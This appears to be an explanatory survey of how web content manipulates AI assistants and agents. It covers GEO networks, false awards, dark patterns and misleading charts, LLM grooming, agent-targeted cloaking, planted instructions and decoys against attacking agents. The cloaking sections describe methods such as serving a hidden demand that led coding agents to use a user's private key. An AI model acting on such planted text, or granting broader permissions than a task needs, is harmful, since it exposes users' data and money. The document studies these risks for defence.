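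Companies want the same result for their products. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means adapting web content so that AI-written answers mention it. Aggarwal and colleagues formalised the idea in a 2023 paper. According to Zhang and colleagues' study of research agents, that paper showed that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues used fixed sets of top search results, so they largely assumed that the AI system had already found the page. Firms that sell GEO also have to get their clients' pages found.

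Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a network in China that does this for money. They invented a company, paid a GEO firm to promote it, and noted which accounts published the articles. They then searched three publishing platforms for other clients of those accounts, and kept following the new accounts they found. They counted an account as part of the network if, for example, it promoted several clients or shared article titles with other accounts. They found 3,755 accounts this way. The 1,985 they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

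Nearly all the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. A growing share ranked the products in a category and put the client first. Such lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025 on the network's main accounts on the platform Bilibili. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, so the articles were hardly meant for human subscribers. Yet only 0.9% of the promotional titles in 2026 mentioned an AI assistant, so a search for text addressed to machines would find almost none of these articles.

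In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which products to buy in the categories that the network targets. Known network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin relied on the network most. Known accounts had written 18% of the pages it cited, most of them on Baidu's own publishing platform.

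In a second set of questions about 14 clients with long campaigns, eight of the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles, so these figures don't show how much the campaigns helped. In the first set, an answer named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time when none did. The popularity some brands already had could also explain this difference.

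Two cases give stronger evidence that the articles work. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of three answers described "one king and four queens", with the network's client as king. The phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts on Bilibili alone. An assistant is unlikely to come up with that ranking without the articles, though it might name a popular brand anyway. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed a GEO service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a product that did not exist and so had no reputation that could explain the result.

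The number of articles published for a client over the previous year had no significant relationship with how often the assistants named it, and a separate check of 40 clients gave the same result. The client's category mattered more. The assistants named clients in at least 79% of answers in five categories, such as exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, such as cat food. Tang and colleagues could not attribute the difference to the presence of a dominant brand.

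A company may sincerely believe its product is the best, and a list on its own website under its own name is ordinary advertising. Readers can see who wrote it and discount it accordingly. The Chinese network prevents this by using accounts that pose as news outlets or experts. Most users would probably object to advice from a disguised advertisement, even if every statement in it were true. An assistant can also disguise an advertisement by repeating a company's openly self-published ranking without saying who wrote it. The assistant is then more at fault than the company.

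The network also moved away from ranked lists after the broadcast, which had used them as its example. Rankings fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional titles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that pose or answer a buyer's question became more common. In early September, the bicycle brand's campaign switched almost entirely to other formats, mainly articles that call rankings or AI answers misleading and then explain the brand's "real" standing. The timing doesn't prove that the network was avoiding detection, but a filter for ranked lists would have missed most of these new articles.

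### An invented award

An invented award is easier to judge, because the claim is false and any user would object to it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid for an order. The researchers added false honours to one business's description, such as a listing in the Michelin guide. In other versions, they used made-up reviews, frightening claims about rivals, or planted instructions.

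The measure was how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected by the false honours, reviews and scare stories. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to influence. False honours and invented popularity worked especially well on the two small models.

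A model that isn't swayed by a false award may have recognised it as false, or it may ignore awards, which would be unfair to a restaurant that really has a Michelin listing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared descriptions with false awards to descriptions with none.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also tested in the imitation shop, where an "Overall Pick" badge at least doubled their chance of buying a product. The badge appeared to come from the shop, while the false honours in the Microsoft market came from the business itself. A sensible buyer would trust the shop's judgement more than a seller's claims about itself. The results are consistent with the models reasoning this way, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

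The largest effect in the Microsoft market came from the order in which proposals arrived, not from what businesses claimed. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. A business with worse food or higher prices could therefore win customers just by replying faster.

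A restaurant that falsely claims an award on its website is probably trying to fool people, so the claim, like an ordinary advertisement, isn't adversarial in the sense used here. It becomes adversarial if the owner adds it to influence AI agents, for instance by putting it in structured data.

### Buttons, defaults and charts

Many websites use deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, to get people to do something they didn't intend. Examples are an expensive delivery option that is already ticked, a false countdown, or a cancel button that is hard to find. Most of these tricks are aimed at people, but they work on agents too.

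*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. In each task, the agent had a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and the page contained one deceptive feature that a careful visitor could avoid. The table shows the results for the generated tasks.

| Visitor | Fell for the deceptive feature | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 81.0% |
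| OpenAI o3 | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 19.6% |

The agents completed nearly every task on versions of the same pages without the deceptive feature. They fell for between 55% and 71% of the 100 real examples, similar to the results on the generated pages, which suggests that the generated pages were not unusually difficult.

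People and agents have different weaknesses. Features that sneak in extra costs or products worked only somewhat more often on GPT-5 (62.5%) than on people (54.5%), but claims that a product is popular worked far more often on GPT-5 (88.6%) than on people (17.7%). Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and those that reason for longer are more vulnerable, although GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in their main test.

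In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a lower average rate of 41% across six agents. They tested the agents on purpose-built shopping, news, streaming and health sites, with one deceptive feature at a time. Although all six agents ran on GPT-4o, the rates ranged from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. Agent-E usually failed to finish its tasks, so its low rate doesn't show that it is safer. Some of the weaker agents got stuck before they reached the deceptive feature, for example by never getting to the checkout.

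Newer models still have trouble with such pages. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required permission to use something, such as photos, files or the user's location. The page let the agent grant a narrow permission that was enough for the task, grant a broader one, or refuse. Every option was labelled correctly, and the researchers changed only how the page presented the options.

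When the page highlighted the broad permission, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the narrow one 64% of the time. This fell to 46% when the page selected the broad permission in advance, and to 40% when it did both. Even then, Luna completed every task, so a user who checked only the outcome would have noticed nothing wrong. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 72% of the time on a neutral page, but only 12% of the time with both changes.

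Nothing on these pages was false, and many ordinary websites highlight the option that their owners prefer. Most users would probably still object if their agent shared a whole photo library when one picture was enough. This steering is even harder for a filter to detect than the restaurant example, because it comes from a button's colour or a ticked box instead of a sentence.

Charts can steer an agent in a similar way. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 140 pairs of office-style tasks in which an agent reads a chart on a web page and submits a decision, such as which region should get priority. The two tasks in each pair are identical except that one has a clear chart and the other has a misleading chart from which a careful reader could still get the right answer.

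Across 13 models, the average success rate fell from 77.4% with clear charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Even the strongest models did much worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.0% to 54.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.6% to 51.4%. In 689 cases, an agent solved the task with the clear chart but failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of these it chose the wrong answer that the chart was designed to suggest. A general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate of six models only slightly, from 40.8% to 45.6%.

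These results show that someone can predict which wrong choice an agent will make and design a page to produce it. Misleading charts fool people too, so agents may be no worse at reading them than their users would be.

### Propaganda for chatbots

The same methods could spread political falsehoods. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites.

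According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had already warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so many copies of a claim that language models learn it in training or find it when they search the web.

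In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that they repeated at least 207 false claims. A test of 15 stories can't have shown that, so 207 is more likely the number of false claims the network published.

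In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that such results show successful grooming. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). They attribute those references to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find a propaganda site because there is nothing better.

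The gap between a third and 5% probably comes partly from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network was known to have spread, and its articles are most likely to turn up in answers to such questions. Timing may matter too, because fact-checkers can publish corrections once a story attracts attention. One question that Alyukov and colleagues took from NewsGuard was whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no references to Pravda sites in the answers. When ChatGPT and Copilot were asked this question and another from NewsGuard for the UTS article, they called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The tests behind the two figures were small, and chatbots change often, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people see this propaganda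 today.

The two explanations can also overlap. A data void explains why a chatbot uses a bad source, but someone may have put that source there on purpose. Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe sites until AI systems repeat them, and treats deliberate grooming as a further cause of the problem. A low success rate is evidence that the Pravda network has limited influence, but its owners may still be trying to manipulate chatbots.

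The network's size is weak evidence of its influence. The Chinese marketing network's clients gained no clear advantage from buying more articles, and Germain needed only one page on a subject that nobody else had written about. If a lack of reliable coverage matters more than the number of planted articles, obscure or very recent topics are probably the most vulnerable, because a few false articles may be all that a chatbot finds.

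## How this differs from search engine manipulation

Website owners have tried to fool search engines since the first ones appeared, and many of their methods are now used on AI agents. Some of these methods come from search engine optimisation (SEO), which means adapting a page so that it ranks higher in search results. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that one old SEO trick, white text on a white background, has turned up in a US court filing. If planted text is only a dishonest form of SEO, it may need no new defences.

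That argument holds that the tricks and the motive are the same, so the same policing will work. It has considerable merit. Hidden text, mass-produced pages and cloaking (showing different visitors different pages) are all older than today's language models. The Chinese marketing network that Tang and colleagues traced wants customers, as search spammers did. Search engines never got rid of spam, but they kept it down well enough that people still use them. An assistant that finds its pages through a search engine benefits from that work. On this view, search companies only have to extend their rules to AI answers, which Google and Microsoft have already done.

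### Web spam before chatbots

In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) described the spamming methods of the time with help from experts at a large search company. They defined spamming as any action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value justifies. Some techniques boosted a page's score, and others hid the boosting from people.

Boosting exploited a common measure of relevance, which multiplied a word's frequency on a page by its rarity across documents. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a frequency of 0.2. It occurs in 4 of 40 documents, which gives a rarity of 10, so the page scores 2. Adding six more copies of the word would raise the score to 3.3 (12 words out of 36, times 10) without adding any information about apples.

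Search engines counted links to a page as a sign of its importance, so spammers built "spam farms", groups of pages that all linked to the one they wanted to promote. They also left links in blog comments and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to.

Search engine spammers hid text by matching it to the background colour, or put links behind one-pixel images. Cloaking was a more thorough method, in which the server recognised a search engine's crawler by its network address or its user agent (the name a program sends when it requests a page) and sent it a different document.

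Search engines removed spam pages when they found them and also changed how they ranked pages. Spammers had stuffed so many words into the keyword tags in page headers that search engines gave those tags little weight or ignored them. Another method relied on reputable pages seldom linking to spam, so it worked whatever trick the spammer had used. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested that a crawler could pose as an ordinary browser to counter cloaking.

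*Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) noted that few researchers had yet studied cloaking, though more did later. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) reviews this research, from early comparisons of the copies of a page served to crawlers and browsers to a 2011 study that tracked cloaking in the results of lucrative searches and a 2016 study of the signals sites used to recognise crawlers.

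Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated from 2002 and 2003 surveys that 10% to 15% of web content was spam. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions at less than a ten-thousandth of that rate, although their search missed instructions with unfamiliar wording and promotional articles without instructions. Search spammers also benefited from making more pages, because each one could carry another link.

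### One hidden sentence

Suppose a hotel hides a white-on-white sentence on its home page that calls it the best family hotel in town.

A search engine of the kind used in 2005 counts the words in the hidden sentence, so the page matches a search for "family hotel" slightly better and may move up a few places. The sentence's meaning makes no difference, and "the worst family hotel in town" would help just as much. People who click on the result don't see the hidden sentence, but they do see the rooms and prices, and they can go back and try another hotel.

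Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a real search for "Kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine. The second result was a page on a spam site, which consisted of a few term definitions and thousands of near-identical pages. People looking for a pharmacy wasted a click if they opened it, but probably few of them mistook it for one.

An AI agent looking for a family hotel may find the page through the same search, but its model then reads the sentence like any other text, as in the bin test. The model may discount the sentence, or it may tell the user that the hotel is known as the best for families. In that case, the user gets a recommendation without seeing the page. If the agent can make bookings, the user may get only a confirmation.

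A hotel could replace a boast on its web page with an instruction to book a room. A search engine would count the words of the instruction like any others, but an AI agent might carry it out, a risk that keyword spam doesn't pose.

The planted sentence will often have no effect. *When Bots Browse* (2026) tested whether agents that read a page and reported on it would pass on product promotions embedded there. In the main test, with ten agents, 87.6% of the combinations of agent and format produced no result. Twelve of the 15 embedding formats failed with every agent, and five agents missed even a visible recommendation in the article's text. However, an agent told to summarise an article has little reason to mention a product, whereas an agent choosing a hotel is looking for this kind of claim.

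The contrast with search was sharper in 2005 than it is today, because search engines now use language models too. AI search also still has to choose which pages to read, and old SEO tricks can influence that choice. The argument that planted content is "only SEO" is strongest for this step and applies much less to what happens once the text is in a model's context.

### Rank, repair and motive

A search spammer needs a high rank because few people look far down a list of results. Rank also matters for AI answers, as Microsoft (2023) explained that Bing's AI centred its answers on high-ranking web pages. But a system that reads several results has all of them in its context, so a page may only need to be among them. Other agents get their text without any search, from an address the user supplies, an email or a tool description. The attack on the coding tool Cline, for example, began with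 the title of a problem report.

Manipulation of AI agents is also harder to fix. When spammers made keyword tags unreliable, search engines could ignore the tags because the rest of the page still showed what it was about. Agent developers can likewise discard comments and hidden text with little loss, but they can't discard visible reviews and product descriptions, because those are what the agent is there to read.

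The claim about motive fits some of the evidence. Sellers who tune their descriptions or publish lists that put themselves first want the same thing as the spammers of 2005. Planted instructions fit the claim less well. Most of those that Khodayari and colleagues counted were meant to disrupt the system reading the page, and few promoted anything. Search spammers gained nothing from making a crawler produce nonsense. Many of the attackers on GitHub wanted access keys, which a ranking formula doesn't have. Some search spam also led people to malware or scams, but the attacker still had to deceive a person after the click.

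### Cloaking for agents

In search cloaking, a site shows the crawler one page and people who click another. Google gives the example of a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows users one about discount drugs. Anyone who clicked could tell that something was wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that when cloaking targets agents, no person sees the mismatch, because the agent reads the page and its user receives only the answer. A suspicious user who opens the page will see the ordinary version.

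AI companies make many of their systems easy to recognise. Their page-fetching programs send names such as ChatGPT-User, and the companies publish the network addresses these programs use, so that site owners can decide whether to let them in. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists other signs that sites can look for, including traces of browser automation software, detectable browser extensions, and behaviour such as filling in a form instantly. Agents that work inside a user's own browser are harder to spot. Columbia Journalism Review reports that AI browsers such as Comet and Atlas appear in site logs as normal Chrome sessions.

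*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, tested the simplest method, which is to check the visitor's declared name. SPLX's website for an invented designer in Portland, Oregon, showed people a normal portfolio but gave AI systems a page that called her a notorious saboteur and listed made-up failures. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

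In a second test, SPLX published the CVs of five invented job candidates and gave AI systems an inflated version of one. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX instead gave Atlas downloaded files of the CVs shown to people, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The other four candidates scored the same both times, so the altered CV very probably caused the difference, although SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition.

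Neither page contained an instruction. An applicant could have put the same inflated claims in an ordinary CV, and the model might have accepted them too. Cloaking hid the claims from recruiters, who would have seen a modest CV if they had opened the page. It is unclear how the site recognised Atlas if Atlas normally looks like Chrome. SPLX mentions a "retrieval mode", so ChatGPT's servers may have fetched the pages with their own user agent.

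Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, used cloaking on a test site to get agents to use a private key stored on the user's computer. The site showed people documentation for a programming interface, but showed agents a demand to authenticate with the key before they could get the documentation. The attack worked on the coding agent Cursor with all three models that Zychlinski tried: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the fake licence fee, the demand looked like part of the task, and a user who received the documentation would have had no reason to investigate.

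The models date from 2025, and Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts. The test shows that cloaking can deliver an attack unseen. No agent received the same demand on a page that everyone could see, so the test can't establish that cloaking made the models more likely to comply.

### Why outside audits miss it

An auditor can only find cloaked text by receiving the page that the victim receives. In Zychlinski's design, the server sends the harmless version to known security crawlers and to any visitor it can't identify. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself by name, so a site could send it the harmless version too. An auditor can claim to be ChatGPT-User but can't send the request from OpenAI's network addresses, so a site that checks both the name and the address will detect the false claim.

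Auditors also have to separate cloaking from ordinary changes, such as new headlines and rotating advertisements. When Chen and colleagues compared two copies of each page fetched with the same browser, 7.2% of sites still seemed to treat one visit differently. They therefore fetched each page three times as Chrome to measure how much it changed on its own, and counted only differences larger than that. Their method found 97% of the changes they had deliberately made to test pages.

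In October 2026, requests were sent to 4,705 of the world's most visited sites. Every request came from the same program in the same place, and only the name the program gave for itself changed.

| Declared name | Sites that refused it | Sites that sent an altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (repeat visit, for comparison) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |
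| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| GPTBot (collects training data for OpenAI) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Sites refused requests much more often than they altered pages. Most altered pages seem to have been technical variants, such as a shorter version for anything that isn't a browser, and the unknown bot received many of them too. These variants can still mislead. When six open models answered questions from the shortened pages, their answers differed materially from answers based on the browser's page far more often than answers based on two copies of the browser's page differed from each other.

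Text meant only for AI systems was rare. Chen and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and one added a preamble for AI readers. The fourth was a major news publisher with advertisements for a bank.

This is good evidence that popular sites seldom cloak text for agents, but weak evidence about scammers, whose sites are unlikely to be among the most visited. Chen and colleagues also sent their requests from different IP addresses than the real fetchers use. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 of the pages that had refused their imitation, it received 77% of them. Most of those sites can evidently tell the real fetcher from an imitation, so they could also show cloaked text only to the real one. The researchers were able to check for this with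 only one company's fetcher and 326 addresses.

### Advertisements that people don't see

The publisher with the bank advertisements was TIME magazine. According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), TIME began serving advertisements on 28 July to the roughly 70 AI agents it lets in. The advertisements appear in Markdown copies of its pages, a plain-text format that models can read easily. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes them as questions and answers about a brand, labelled as sponsored.

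Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one article under the names of different browsers and crawlers. Chrome, Safari and Googlebot received the same 303-kilobyte page. Anthropic's, Perplexity's and one of OpenAI's crawlers received 13 kilobytes of text, while two other OpenAI names got nothing. The article had no advertisement, but the Markdown copy of a list of inventions included questions and answers about Ally Bank. The page people saw didn't mention the bank. By October, when Chen and colleagues ran their test, TIME was serving its agent pages to every AI name they tried.

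Giving machines a stripped-down copy of a page is an old and often harmless practice. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted that a few sites sent search engines pages without menus or advertisements, and thought some search engines might welcome this. TIME's copies also leave out the clutter, but they add advertisements that human readers never see. The label identifies who supplied the text, but it helps the user only if the model includes it in its answer. Digiday reports that nobody yet knows whether models treat such advertisements differently from articles.

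Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces the advertisements, told Digiday that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing a person, because "you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT". That is probably an exaggeration, since an advertisement can affect only answers that draw on the page. A page at the top of Google's results also reached nearly everyone who typed the same query, but those people could see which site they were reading, whereas people reading an AI answer may not be able to see where it came from.

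### Who can punish whom

Microsoft acted before Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported a new rule in July 2024 against content that attempts prompt injection on Bing's language models. Sites that broke it risked being ranked lower or removed from the results. In February 2026 Microsoft rewrote the guidelines to also cover its assistant, Copilot. Search Engine Journal reports that the rewrite expanded the brief mention of prompt injection into a full section and extended the rule on keyword stuffing to text designed to trigger AI citations.

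Google followed in May 2026 by expanding the definition of spam in its spam policies. The earlier definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Search into ranking content highly. The new one also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the two main features it covers are AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* notes that the change came while many publishers were looking for ways to get into AI answers.

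Google uses the same penalties as before. It detects violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and may then lower a site's rank or remove it from the results. Sites that keep trying to evade the rules can lose access to features such as Top Stories and have more of their pages removed. The older bans on cloaking, hidden text and mass-produced pages of little value still apply. The hotel with the hidden sentence would therefore be taking a real risk if it relies on Google for customers.

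Google can enforce its rules only within Google Search, though. A page can contain instructions for ChatGPT or a coding agent without trying to influence Google's answers. Even if Google removes the page from its results for some other reason, an agent that already has the address can still open it. A later penalty also does little to deter a scammer who uses a disposable domain and needs only one visit from an agent to steal a payment or a password.

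Google's spam policies may not cover some content aimed at AI agents. Google defines cloaking as showing different content to users and search engines to manipulate rankings and mislead users. TIME shows Googlebot the same page as its readers, so its advertisements for agents appear to fall outside that definition. The ban on hidden text applies to text placed solely to manipulate search engines, which doesn't clearly cover a hidden instruction for an agent to send money. Unlike Bing, Google has no separate rule on planted instructions, although it reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects.

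One existing penalty also depends on the searcher's location. Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a well-ranked site hosts mainly to benefit from the site's standing, such as a casino page on a medical website. Google can penalise such a page manually for users outside the European Economic Area, but for users inside it, Google may only rank the page separately from the rest of the site.

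AI companies with their own search index can punish sites as search engines do. Perplexity, which has a licensing agreement with TIME, blocked the magazine's agent advertisements from influencing its index within two weeks of Digiday's first report. *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Perplexity also warned that publishers who use such advertisements risk a lower reputation in the index. This supports the view that search engines' existing methods can carry over to AI agents. But Perplexity's decision protects only its own users. The other companies whose agents TIME admits have to make their own decisions, and a developer whose agent opens addresses directly has no ranking to lower and can only block the site.

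### When search spam delivers the page

Some attacks combine old and new methods, using search spam to bring an agent to a page and planted text to manipulate the agent once it is there. The fake software documentation that demanded a $3 licence worked this way. Zychlinski describes the same route, in which a user makes a harmless request and a web search leads the agent to the attacker's site.

Search policing is most useful against these attacks, because an agent that relies on search is unlikely to read a page that the search engine has demoted. Cloaking can get around this policing. Older search spam had to reach the search engine to have any effect, so the search engine always had a copy of it. In a combined attack, the search engine may receive only a useful page. Zychlinski's design would send Googlebot the harmless documentation, which could rank on its merits, while an agent that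 followed the search result would get the demand for a key.

To catch a site that shows different text to AI agents, a search company would have to visit it posing as an agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI answer engines fetch each page a second time, posing as a browser, and flag any text missing from the browser's copy. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina recommended a similar check for crawlers in 2005. This check would expose the inflated CV and TIME's advertisements, but not text that a site sends to everyone. Chen and colleagues found wording typical of text aimed at AI systems in the pages that 77 sites sent to such systems, and 76 of those sites sent the same text to browsers.

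## Notices and traps set by site owners

Much of the text that site owners address to AI systems is meant to protect the site, and Khodayari and colleagues found protective wording on most of the hosts in their collection. A notice tells automated visitors what they may do with a page, such as whether they may train a model on it. A bot test prompts an automated visitor to reveal that it is automated. A crawler trap wastes the time and computing power of programs that collect pages in bulk. A decoy is a false target, such as an invented password, placed where only an intruder should find it.

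A site owner who posts a notice openly asks for something and leaves the decision to the reader. Tests, traps and decoys usually work only if the machine doesn't recognise them, so it is harder to say when an owner is entitled to use them.

### Notices and bot tests

The best-known notice is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to stay out of. Crawlers can ignore it. Some owners also put a notice in the page itself, where a language model will read it. This does little to prevent training on the page, because the company training the model has already copied the page by the time the model processes the notice.

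Site owners usually test for bots by hiding a request for a telltale phrase on the page. This takes almost no effort, but it can wrongly flag people. White text on a white background usually stays in the accessibility tree, so a blind job applicant's screen reader may read the request aloud, and the applicant may comply. An applicant who used an AI tool only to fix grammar could also fail the test.

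Reddit tried to detect copying with a test post that needed no instructions for AI agents. In October 2025, it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three companies that copy web pages in bulk, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) says only Google's search crawler could reach the post, and compares it to a marked banknote. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or its suppliers had copied the post from Google's results pages.

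The inference is strong if the post appeared nowhere else, but the post alone can't show which company did the copying, and the account comes from one side of a lawsuit. Unlike a hidden request, this method would also work on a model trained to ignore planted instructions, because the model only has to repeat what it read.

### Mazes for crawlers

Nepenthes, a free program that a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025, generates endless pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. It sends each page slowly, so a crawler that follows every link can spend a long time there without putting much load on the site's server. The owner can also fill the pages with nonsense text in the hope that an AI company will train on it. The developer warns that the program can't distinguish AI crawlers from search crawlers, so a site that uses it will probably disappear from search results.

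Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a milder version called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects a bot crawling a site against the owner's wishes, it adds links that people can't see, leading to AI-generated pages. These pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, to avoid spreading misinformation. Few people would follow several such links in a row, so Cloudflare also uses the links to identify bots and recognise them elsewhere.

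Neither maze has to contain an instruction, so a search for planted instructions would miss both. Operators can limit how many pages their crawlers take from one site, so a well-run crawler probably wastes few resources in a maze. An agent that opens two or three pages to answer a question is even less likely to get stuck in one.

### Poison as protest

Some critics of AI companies want to damage the models themselves. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks site owners to feed AI crawlers corrupted training data, mainly code with subtle errors. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity.

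The campaign drew on research that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In the experiments, about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, and the number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that the protest will work, because the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a protester's pages have to get through a company's filters. Making a model fail on one rare phrase is also much easier than making it worse at programming in general.

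If the protest did work, it would harm other people as well as the AI company. Someone who later ran the model's faulty code could not trace the error to the page it came from.

### Decoys for AI intruders

Security teams have long planted canaries, false credentials or files that nobody has a reason to use, so that any use raises an alarm. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposed adapting such decoys to language models that carry out attacks, with misdirection, bait designed for a model, and loops that keep it busy. The security company Tracebit has since tested a version it calls a context bomb.

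As of July 2026, a context bomb was a short text placed inside a canary (a decoy) and worded to trigger safety refusals from the attacking model or its provider. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models in a test cloud account. The agent gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without a canary and in 5% of runs with a context bomb. Because the comparison runs had no canary, the test did not separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy.

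The October test fixed this by including ordinary canaries in both conditions. It also used the term more broadly, for nine kinds of deception, such as a forged security report that labels real targets as decoys, encrypted material that draws the agent into trying to crack it, and a recovery service that responds slowly. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs with seven models. Each agent started with limited access to an Amazon cloud account and had two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain more privileges.

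| Measure | Ordinary canaries only | All nine deceptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that context bombs cut attack success by up to 91%, measured in objectives per run. The share of runs with any success, which matters more to a company with one valuable database, fell from 99% to 19%. The reported 23-fold rise in cost includes money spent on failed runs, so it mostly restates the fall in objectives. The cost of a run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, depending on the model.

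The averages also hide large differences between models. Four of the seven, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, never reached an objective with all the deceptions in place, and the forged report alone cut their successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, though it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and expects its techniques to appear in training data before long. The company openly says that it sells decoys. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) cites research from two other security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, that also found AI models often fall for decoys.

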